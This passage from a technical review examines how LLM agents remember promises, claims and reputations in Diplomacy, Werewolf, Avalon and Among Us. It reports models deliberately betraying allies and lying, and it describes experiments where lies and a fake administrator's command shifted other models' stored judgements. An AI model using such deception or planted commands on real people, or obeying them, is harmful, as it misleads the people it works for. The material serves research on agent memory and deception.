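The harness makes it harder for an agent to keep a promise of support. Its order prompt lists the legal moves of the agent's own units and the support they can give each other, but not the support they can give another country's units. The map description does list foreign units that could support the agent's moves. An agent playing France can therefore look up what help to request from England, but has to work out for itself which orders would help England in return.

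A model that tries to keep its promise can also write an invalid order. In the benchmark, the game engine rejected 6–14% of orders. The harness asks the model to try again, and if that fails, it orders the unit to hold its position. It does the same if the model sends unreadable output or takes longer than 30 seconds. England, or a judge who sees only the final orders, can't distinguish such a hold from a decision not to help.

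Invalid orders are unlikely to explain most of the broken support promises unless the model made far more mistakes when supporting foreign units than it did overall. But models of Mistral-Small's size rarely gave support orders at all, and 35% of its promises were promises of support. Even if its summary contained the promise, it may not have known how to give the order, or may not have thought to.

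The first judge may also have counted statements that were not firm promises. It was told to include phrases such as "Let's..." and "We should...", so it could count a proposal that England turned down. It was also told to include conditional offers, but if France wrote "I will support you if you leave the Channel" and England stayed, France had no obligation. The second judge was told to consider the promises and France's later actions, but its instructions had no separate place for England's reply.

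To check the first judge, Duffy and colleagues had three copies of GPT-4o, set to different levels of randomness, label the same 50 messages. The copies agreed 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.5. This implies that they would have agreed about 68% of the time by chance, so their judgments were only moderately consistent. Copies of one model can also make the same mistakes, so a comparison with human judges would better show whether the labels were right.

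The broken-promise rates are therefore reasonable evidence that these models often didn't do what they had told other players they would do. They are much weaker evidence of deceit, and no evidence of how often a summary left out the promise. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Separating deceit from a lost promise

The second judge could label a broken promise as a response to pressure, an opportunistic move, part of a long-term strategy or "chaotic", meaning without strategic or verbal backing. It had no label for a forgotten promise or a failed order. Its prompt also did not include France's summary or diary, so it had to infer the reason from the promise and the moves alone.

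The harness produces better evidence than the judges used. France's messages contain the promise, its summary should contain its intentions, and the order prompt makes it write out its reasoning before it gives orders. Comparing these texts would separate many of the possible causes:

| Summary or diary | Reasoning and orders | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Records the promise and a plan to break it | France does not support England | Deliberate betrayal |
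| Records the promise and a plan to keep it | France finds a better move and explains why | Change of plan |
| Records the promise and a plan to keep it | France writes an invalid support order | Failed order |
| Records the promise and a plan to keep it | France never mentions it and moves elsewhere | Use loss |
| Gives the wrong province or season | France follows the mistaken version | Distortion |
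| Omits the promise | France never mentions it and moves elsewhere | Possible memory loss |

The last row is the hardest to interpret. France may have left out the promise because it no longer affected its plans, and the original messages may still have been in the order prompt. To test whether the omission changed the decision, a researcher would have to restore the promise and run the decision again. The model's written reasons may also leave out a consideration that affected its choice.

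Peskov, Cheng and colleagues found a more direct way to identify lies among human players. They collected 17,289 Diplomacy messages for which senders recorded whether they meant each message to be truthful and receivers recorded whether they believed it. A harness could similarly have a model privately mark each promise as sincere or false when sending it. The model is prompted for its intentions in the summary only after it has read the round's messages, so its answer cannot distinguish a lie from a sincere promise that it abandoned a few minutes later.

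France could break a sincere promise without having forgotten it. For instance, a message from Germany might have persuaded France that England was about to attack. But if France marked a promise as false when it made it, memory loss is not needed to explain the later breach.

At least some of the betrayals in these games were deliberate, rather than the result of an agent forgetting an alliance. A screenshot in Duffy's account of the project shows the private diaries of Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing France, and o3, playing Italy, as they plotted to betray each other. Every's launch article also describes models that lied outright. The developers chose these examples because they were striking, so the examples do not show how common deliberate betrayal was.

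Duffy and colleagues have published their code and a dataset of results. If the saved games include every summary and diary entry, other researchers could sort the broken promises by cause without running new games.

### Better orders with less history

Some results suggest that giving these agents more history would not necessarily improve their play. Duffy and colleagues noticed that earlier orders influenced the models' choices, so in one experiment, with Devstral-Small playing all seven powers, they removed past orders from the order prompt. A clearly larger share of orders then succeeded. The history was accurate, so the improvement came from lower use loss.

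The same experiment has an even simpler example of use loss. The prompt already included every move available to the agent's units, mixed in with details about nearby enemies and supply centers. Repeating the moves in a short list at the end of the prompt led to more successful orders. The list contained no new information, so it must have helped by making the moves easier to find or more prominent. Adding an explanation of support and 12 examples also helped, though mostly with ordinary moves.

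An order succeeds if the unit does what the player wanted, but a successful order can still be a bad one. France can successfully move into an empty province while an ally prepares to attack Paris. The history of past orders is the best evidence the harness provides about who attacked whom. An agent without that history might give more successful orders and still trust the wrong neighbor. The experiment measured orders in a single phase, so it could not detect that harm.

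The benefit may also be smaller for better models. Most models gave more invalid orders as they acquired more units, which made their prompts longer. The number barely changed for o3 and o3-pro. Longer prompts may not have caused the errors, because having more units also makes decisions harder, but these two models evidently coped better with both.

The wording of the instructions had a large effect on play even when the agent had the same information. Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time with the original prompt and 24.1% with a much more aggressive one. Devstral-Small, playing France, won 3 of 10 games with the original prompt and 9 of 10 with the aggressive one, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The aggressive prompt included the line "Centers I will capture: (must be >0)". This gives an agent a reason to attack a neighbor it promised to leave alone, even if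 it remembers the promise.

Remembering a promise can also lower a player's score. The score is the sum of the years a player survives and its supply centers, plus a bonus for winning early. o3 beat Kimi-K2 by an average of 3.1 points when players could not talk, a statistically significant difference. Its lead fell to 0.65 points when they could talk, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with other players made it reluctant to take their territory.

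Kimi-K2 may instead have gained more from negotiating than o3 did. But if the suggestion is right, o3 remembered its obligations well enough that they lowered its score, and forgetting them might have raised it. A researcher therefore can't judge an agent's memory by its score alone. For example, France might do better without a record of its own promises, at least until England retaliated, though losing its record of England's betrayals would probably hurt it.

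### Replaying one position

Duffy and colleagues also developed Critical State Analysis, a method that is well suited to testing memory, although they did not use it for that. It saves one position and replays a single phase 30 to 120 times under different conditions. This takes about an eightieth of the tokens needed to play the same number of full games, and an experiment with 120 replays can cost less than $10. They used the method in the experiments on past orders and lists of moves.

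They also used it to study persuasion. They set up a position in 1920 in which every power considered Turkey an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to improve these relationships. Mistral-Small played the other six powers. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. Lies led a power to drop the "enemy" label in 11% of attempts, and a fake administrator's command did so in 31%.

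The persuasion results matter for memory because the label carries over into later prompts. If Turkey tells a convincing lie, Mistral-Small may label Turkey "neutral" or "friendly" and continue to read that label after the lie has left the context. An opponent can therefore deliberately introduce errors into a model's notes. Each trial covered only one phase, so the experiment did not test how long the new labels lasted or whether they changed anyone's orders.

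A researcher could use Critical State Analysis to replay the Holland decision with different memories, like the replays proposed for Germany's attack on Burgundy. France would choose its orders with the message slot empty in some replays and full in others, while the other six powers' orders stayed fixed. The researcher would then count how often France kept its promise in each condition.

The number of replays determines how small an effect the test can detect. If France keeps its promise about half the time, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two conditions with $n$ replays each is roughly

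$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}$$

This is about 25 percentage points with 30 replays per condition and 13 points with 120. Thirty replays would detect only a very large effect, such as France keeping its promise 80% of the time with the messages and 40% without them.

It would be better to choose many positions at random from real games and replay each one fewer times, because more replays of the same position would not show whether the result applies elsewhere. For example, a summary may preserve a simple promise about Holland but garble an agreement among three countries. If researchers picked only the most dramatic betrayals, they would not learn what causes most broken promises.

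Two more conditions would be useful to test in this harness. The first would add the legal orders for supporting foreign units to the prompt. If France then supported England much more often, the main problem would have been finding the right order rather than remembering the promise. The second would keep the promise in the summary but remove France's stated intention to keep or break it. If France's behavior then changed, the summary had preserved an earlier decision as well as the promise itself. Without this condition, a researcher could mistake the effect of that decision for the effect of better memory.

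Critical State Analysis can also test older agreements, such as the one between France and Italy. If France remembers the agreement and leaves Rome alone, it gives up a possible gain now but may keep a useful ally for several years. Measuring that later benefit, however, would require much of the computation that the method saves by not playing full games.

### Other Diplomacy agents

*Richelieu* (2024), an earlier Diplomacy agent, used memory mainly to learn from other games. It combined planning, based on memory and reflection, with negotiation and social reasoning, and it added to its memory by playing against itself, without human help. If an agent lost more often without such a memory, this would show that experience from earlier games was useful, but not whether the agent remembered what it had promised Austria in the current game. To test that, a researcher would have to keep the lessons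 from earlier games and remove only the record of the current one.

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent uses tools to move troops, send messages and check the state of the game. As in the Civilization games, it can therefore fail to look up information it needs. An agent that attacks an ally may have lost its record of the alliance, or may not have checked the board before acting. A log of its tool calls would show whether it had checked.

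Softmax runs a continuing Diplomacy league for language-model players. Before each spring and fall movement phase, the players simultaneously write one public message and up to six private letters each. If this is the only exchange before the orders, players cannot answer an offer until the next phase, so even a simple agreement depends on memory between phases. For example, England might propose an attack in the spring and receive "I accept" in the fall, and it would have to remember its offer to understand the reply.

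*Age of LLM* (2026) uses a different game, in which two models fight a war and negotiate. It avoids part of this problem by recording some agreements in software. Each agent is told in its prompt that it keeps no hidden memory between turns, and that a long-run reputation covering honesty, bluffing and broken promises is "the only persistent signal you carry". This reputation resembles the trust scores in the negotiation experiments, which preserved a judgment about a player but not the events behind it.

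A formal ceasefire is binding in *Age of LLM*, unlike promises made in ordinary messages. Once both sides accept one, the game blocks conventional attacks for three turns and marks the ceasefire as active in the state that each agent reads. An agent can still launch a nuclear bomb at a higher price, but a bad summary or memory loss cannot explain the launch, because the prompt contains both the ceasefire and the price.

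A Diplomacy harness could likewise save each promise that both players confirmed and show it in the order prompt, without making it binding. This would extend the scheduling invitee's promise list to a game where players can gain by breaking their word. It would also make vague offers less useful, so part of its effect would come from changing the game rather than from reminding players of what they had forgotten.

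## Social deduction games: daily summaries and memories of past games

A Diplomacy agent with a poor summary may forget what it promised. In a hidden-role game, the greater danger is that the agent loses track of what other players said and when. A statement often means little except in relation to another statement or a vote, so a summary can report every statement correctly and still lose the connections between them. For example, a werewolf who accuses a teammate and then votes for someone else has made a revealing mistake, but an agent can notice it only if it has a record of both the accusation and the vote.

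### Who claimed to be the Seer first

The AIWolfDial competition uses a five-player version of Werewolf. One player is the werewolf and two are ordinary villagers. The Seer checks one player each night and learns whether that player is the werewolf. The fifth player, called the possessed, secretly helps the werewolf but appears human to the Seer.

Suppose an agent is playing a villager. On the first day, Ana announces, "I'm the Seer, and Ben is the werewolf." Ben replies, "No, I'm the Seer, and Ana is the werewolf." Assume that one of them is the Seer and is telling the truth, so the other is the werewolf.

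If Ana is the liar, Ana had to choose whom to accuse before anyone had claimed to be the Seer, and had only a 1 in 4 chance of picking the real one. If Ben is the liar, picking the real Seer was easy, because Ana had just claimed the role. Suppose also that a werewolf is as likely to open with a false claim as to answer an accusation with one. Then

$$P(\text{Ana is the Seer}) = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1}{4}} = 80\%$$

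and the villager should vote for Ben. If Ben had spoken first, the same reasoning would favor voting for Ana.

Now suppose the agent reads only a summary stating that Ana and Ben both claim to be the Seer and that each calls the other the werewolf. The summary is accurate but omits who claimed first, so the agent's chance of voting for the werewolf falls from 80% to 50%. A wrong vote removes the Seer and probably loses the game. The agent cannot recover the order by asking Ana and Ben, since both may say they spoke first. Adding "Ana claimed first" to the summary would have preserved this information.

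The exact figure depends on the assumptions, but the order of the claims favors Ana if a werewolf's chance of answering an accusation with a false claim is more than a quarter of its chance of opening with one. This reasoning doesn't hold if the first claimant accuses nobody, because a liar then doesn't have to guess.

### Summaries at the end of each day

In *Enhancing Consistency of Werewolf AI through Dialogue Summarization and Persona Information*, Tanaka, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) built Werewolf agents that summarize each day's discussion when it ends. The agents prompt a language model to write an entry for each player, including the results of the Seer's checks, whom the player suspects and why, and any contradictions. The next day's prompt contains these summaries and the full text of that day's messages. Each day is summarized separately, so a claim passes through only one summary,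 whereas the 2023 Avalon memory summarized its own summaries.

The prompt has no instruction to record who claimed a role first or how each player voted. Like the summary about Ana and Ben, its sample summary leaves out who claimed first, listing two players who claimed to be the Seer in order of player number. The model can preserve the order of claims without being told to. In one summary that Tanaka and colleagues print, Agent 3 "initially claimed to be the Seer" and then faced a counterclaim from Agent 5.

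They judged consistency by reading the log of one game their agents played against each other. They cite a villager who addressed another player as the Seer on the second day as evidence that the summaries worked, since the villager had remembered a claim from earlier in the game. But the villager had accepted a false claim as fact. The other player was the possessed, and the village had voted out the real Seer the day before. The possessed then admitted the lie and joined the werewolf in voting out the villager.

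Tanaka and colleagues also note that each agent voted for the player it had said it would. This does not test the summaries, because the declaration was still in that day's messages.

The same game shows that the order of claims can mislead. Judging from the players' later comments, the possessed claimed to be the Seer first, during the opening greetings. The Seer had not yet checked anyone, so the possessed could claim the role without guessing whom to accuse. The next day, the werewolf called the real Seer's later claim suspicious, and three of the five players voted the Seer out. A useful summary would therefore record what each claimant reported as well as who spoke first.

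Every agent in the study had both summaries and a persona, so the study could not separate their effects. The personas, which included a proud king and a cheerful student, probably explain the agents' steady tone, and the summaries may explain what the agents remembered from earlier days. A better test would compare agents with neither, with each alone and with both, and count contradictions over many games. A control in which agents see the full history would also be easy to run, since a few days of talk among five players easily fit in a modern context window.

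*Beyond What to Say* (Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues, 2026) describes a later agent from the same group that still summarizes each day. The agent also stores its private thoughts, each with a timestamp and the message that prompted it, and retrieves the most relevant ones when someone says something similar. The timestamps could help preserve the order of claims, although the search gives older thoughts less weight. The experiment compares ways of deciding when to speak, so it does not show whether either kind of memory helps.

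A player-by-player summary can also make one accusation look like several. If Ana accuses Eli and three others repeat it, the summary has four entries against Eli, though perhaps only Ana had a reason. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, found a related problem in group decisions outside games. Four agents pooled facts about several options. A separate model then read the facts, each listed with the names of the agents who held it, and chose an option. The model gave extra weight to facts with many names. When all four agents held the misleading facts and only one agent held each useful fact, removing or shuffling the names raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points.

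A Werewolf agent needs to keep names in its summary, because it matters who made an accusation. The summary could record who made the accusation first and who only repeated it.

### Reputations in repeated Avalon

In *WereWolf-Plus* (2025), agents summarize the debate before each vote and, in later games, look up past summaries that resemble the current one. The search favors summaries from games the agent won. But a win is weak evidence that a particular vote was right, since a player can vote badly and still win because of teammates.

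*Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) studied what agents remember about each other. Copies of GPT-5.1 played 188 games of Avalon, including a series of 50 with the same five players, named Alice, Bob, Charlie, Diana and Eve. In each game, the players received new roles at random, three good and two evil.

After each game, every agent learned all the roles and wrote a reflection with two or three sentences about its own play and a brief observation about each other player's style. In the next game, the agent read its last three self-assessments and its accumulated observations about the others. Agents could read the current game's discussion and votes, but they had no record of votes, teams or statements from earlier games unless a reflection mentioned them.

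The agents used these memories in their discussions, where Ellawela found 105 references to past games. In game 3, Bob wanted to start with Alice and Diana because both "tend to play pretty straightforwardly early". By game 20, Alice and Diana had received the most positive descriptions, and Bob and Eve the fewest. In the remaining 30 games, Alice and Diana filled 150 places on approved teams, 45.6% more than the 103 filled by Bob and Eve. The difference fell to 38% when cases in which leaders picked themselves were excluded.

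These reputations gave no information about a player's new role, since everyone had the same 40% chance of being evil in each game. They may even have reflected luck in earlier role draws. Agents called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which Bob was good and never after games in which Bob was evil. For Alice, the counts were 28 and 1. The agents wrote these words after learning the roles, and an agent that has just learned Bob was evil is unlikely to call Bob straightforward. A player who drew more good roles would therefore receive more praise. Over 20 games, it is normal for the luckiest of five players to draw five or six more good roles than the unluckiest.

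The team counts are also limited evidence that reputation caused the difference. They cover only four players in one series of games and don't adjust for the roles those players held at the time. The models might favor Alice for another reason, such as because her name comes first in the list. Counting how often leaders picked Alice in games without memory would test this.

### When a label is useful evidence

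A memory of someone's style can help if it records how that player behaves in each role. Suppose Bob usually speaks early when good (80% of games) but not when evil (30%). If Bob speaks early in a new game, the probability that Bob is evil falls from 40% to

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.3}{0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.8} = 20\%$$

If Bob stays quiet, the probability rises to 70%. The memory is useful because it helps the agent interpret what Bob does now. The label "Bob is trustworthy" leaves the probability at 40%, and an agent that treats the label as evidence about Bob's role will trust him too much in two games out of five. Opponent profiles in poker carry less of this risk because new cards do not put a player on a different side.

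Misplaced trust also makes a model's beliefs easier to manipulate. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 configurations of open-weight models on accusations from Werewolf games. Each model reported how far an accusation changed its beliefs, on a scale from −3 to +3. When a model already trusted the accuser, its suspicion of the accused rose by an average of 0.94 for village-side accusers and 0.96 for werewolf-side accusers. When it distrusted a werewolf-side accuser, the average rise was only 0.14.

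The models could not see the accusers' roles, so giving equal weight to accusers they trusted equally was not a mistake in itself. It would be a mistake to base that trust on a good reputation from games in which the accuser had a different role. Yang and colleagues did not test reputations from earlier games, but if trust based on them works the same way, an evil player with a good reputation could easily turn the group against someone else.

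Some Avalon agents recognized the risk. In game 35, Bob warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap if either of you rolled evil". Eve also wanted to avoid reusing trusted pairs and suggested Bob and Charlie instead. The advice was sound, but Bob and Eve had the weakest reputations, so they also stood to gain from it. Ellawela reports that such warnings later became standard practice. The team counts combine games 21 to 50, so they do not show whether leaders followed the advice.

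To find out whether memory changed who won, Ellawela compared 60 games in which agents remembered earlier games with 60 in which they did not, using the same numbers of players:

| Players | Evil wins with memory | Evil wins without memory |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 6 | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 7 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 8 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 9 | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
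| Total | 40 of 60 | 48 of 60 |

Evil players won 67% of games with memory and 80% without. Memory may have helped the good side more because evil players mostly already know who their teammates are. But chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one comparison in ten, and games that share a memory are not independent. The experiment also never gave agents the full transcripts of earlier games, so it does not show what the reflections left out.

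### Suspicion scores instead of text

An agent can also keep a running estimate of who is lying. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of memory, a belief store, with a recent window in a Minecraft version of Among Us. Two imposters try to kill six crewmates. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or voting out both imposters. With the recent window, an agent read a list of its latest steps. With the belief store, a model kept notes on each player and a suspicion score from 0 to 1, which it could change by at most 0.3 per step.

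Imposters won 47 of 96 games with the window and 40 of 96 with the belief store, a difference that could easily be chance. Two more models also won less often as imposter with the belief store: Gemini 3 Flash won 35% of its games with the window and 29% with the belief store, and Gemma 4 31B won 65% and 46%. Across all four models, imposters won about 95 of 192 games with the window and 76 of 192 with the belief store, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

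Imposters already know who the imposters are, so their scores mainly tracked who suspected them. These results therefore don't show that belief stores are bad at catching liars. Agents with the window also had a simpler set of suspicion scores and summaries of past meetings, so the two memories differed less than their names suggest.

Crewmates need to remember what others claimed more than imposters do, but Ahn and colleagues never changed the crewmates' memory without also changing their planning method. When crewmates switched from a belief store with step-by-step planning to a window with long-term planning, the imposters' win rate rose from 44% to 52% with Qwen3.6-27B and fell from 60% to 25% with GPT-4.1-mini. Crewmates won only 7 of the 192 games with these two models by voting out the imposters. Their other wins came from finishing tasks, so win rates in this game are a poor measure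 of how well agents detect lies.

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, had ordinary code keep the estimates in a nine-player Werewolf game. For each agent, the code stores the probability $b$ that another player has a given role, and updates it after each relevant claim, check, vote or death that the agent can see:

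$$\ln\frac{b_{\text{new}}}{1-b_{\text{new}}} = \ln\frac{b_{\text{old}}}{1-b_{\text{old}}} + w\,d\,c$$

Here $w$ is the weight of that type of event, $d$ is the direction it points, and $c$ is how credible the agent finds its source. With three werewolves among eight other players, each player starts with a 37.5% chance of being one. If $wdc$ is 0.8 for one of them, that player's chance rises to 57%.

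The researchers chose the weights by hand, so the probabilities may be wrong. Separate estimates for each player also lose connections between claims. For example, giving Ana and Ben each a 50% chance of being the Seer does not record that exactly one of them is. If the village later learns that Ana was lying, it cannot infer from these scores alone that Ben was telling the truth.

The good side won 20.5% of 200 games when agents did not see the estimates and 39% of 200 matched games when they did, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Witches, good players who can poison someone, also poisoned their own side less often when they saw the estimates, in 4 of 11 attempts compared with 22 of 29 without them.

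The code used only events that the agent could already see, so any benefit probably came from lower use loss. But it is not clear that the estimates themselves helped. The good side won 25.3% of games when only good players saw the estimates and 31.3% when only werewolves did. If the estimates mainly helped players find werewolves, the good side should have won more often when only its players saw them. Agents also chose the target that the estimates favored only about 21% of the time. In the comparison games, the prompt kept its belief-oriented structure but contained no estimates, and this altered prompt may itself have affected play.

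Gao and colleagues then told agents more forcefully to follow the estimates, but agreement rose only from 25% to 28%. The good side won 36.2% of 80 games, down from 41.2%, which is well within the margin of error. The top suspect was often only slightly more suspicious than the next, so following the estimates more closely would not necessarily have helped.

### Votes and quest results as constraints

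A program can preserve the connections between facts by storing the facts as conditions that any assignment of roles must satisfy. *CSP4SDG* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to translate a game's log into such conditions. Ordinary code then rules out every assignment of roles that contradicts a known fact and scores the rest by how well they fit what players said and how they voted.

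In six-player Avalon, there are 15 possible pairs of evil players. Suppose a quest by Ana, Ben and Cleo fails. At least one of them must be evil, which leaves 12 pairs. If a quest by Ana, Dev and Eli also fails, 9 pairs remain, and Ana is in 5 of them. Ana's chance of being evil has risen from 33% to 56%, while the sixth player's has fallen to 11%. A summary containing only "two quests failed" would leave all 15 pairs possible.

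A successful quest doesn't rule out evil players on the team, since they can choose to let it succeed. In Ellawela's study, evil players did this early in 27 of 76 five-player games at the lowest reasoning setting and in 9 of 12 at higher settings. A note that Eve "was on two successful missions" may therefore be true without being good evidence that Eve can be trusted.

The program treats statements and votes as weaker evidence than quest results. An assignment $a$ gets the score

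$$S(a) = w_A^{\,k(a)} \left(1 + \sum_{h} w_h\right)$$

where $k(a)$ is the number of direct claims that would be true under $a$, and $w_A$ is a large weight. The sum adds a small weight $w_h$ for each vote or suspicion that fits. Dividing each score by the total gives a probability.

Xu and colleagues compared this program with a language model that read the conversation and public events, and with the same model when it also received the program's results. The figures below are the average probability that each method gave to a player's true role, in games where no good player lied about their own:

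| Game and point of view | Program | Model alone | Model with the program's results | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avalon, outside observer | 34% | 14% | 19% | 27% |
| Avalon, good player with no special knowledge | 60% | 13% | 12% | 33% |
| Mafia, outside observer | 73% | 56% | 69% | 68% |
| Mafia, member of the mafia | 100% | 59% | 89% | 100% |

The model's errors were largely use loss. In the second row, it scored 12%, although copying the table of probabilities it had would have scored 60%. Members of the mafia know everyone's side from the start, yet the model alone gave the correct roles an average probability of only 59%. In Avalon, the model was GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-v3 did little better. All three are old, and current models may reason about roles much more accurately.

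Using more of the conversation did not always help the program, either. For an outside observer in Mafia, its single best guess was 90% accurate when it used only known facts and 76% accurate when it also used players' claims and suspicions, although the average probability it gave to the true roles rose from 70% to 73%.

But the program would not help the villager choose between Ana and Ben. It weighs their claims to be the Seer equally regardless of who spoke first, so their accusations against each other cancel out and it gives each a 50% chance of being the Seer. To use the order, it would need the time of each claim and a rule that gives an accusation less weight when the accused has already claimed to be the Seer.
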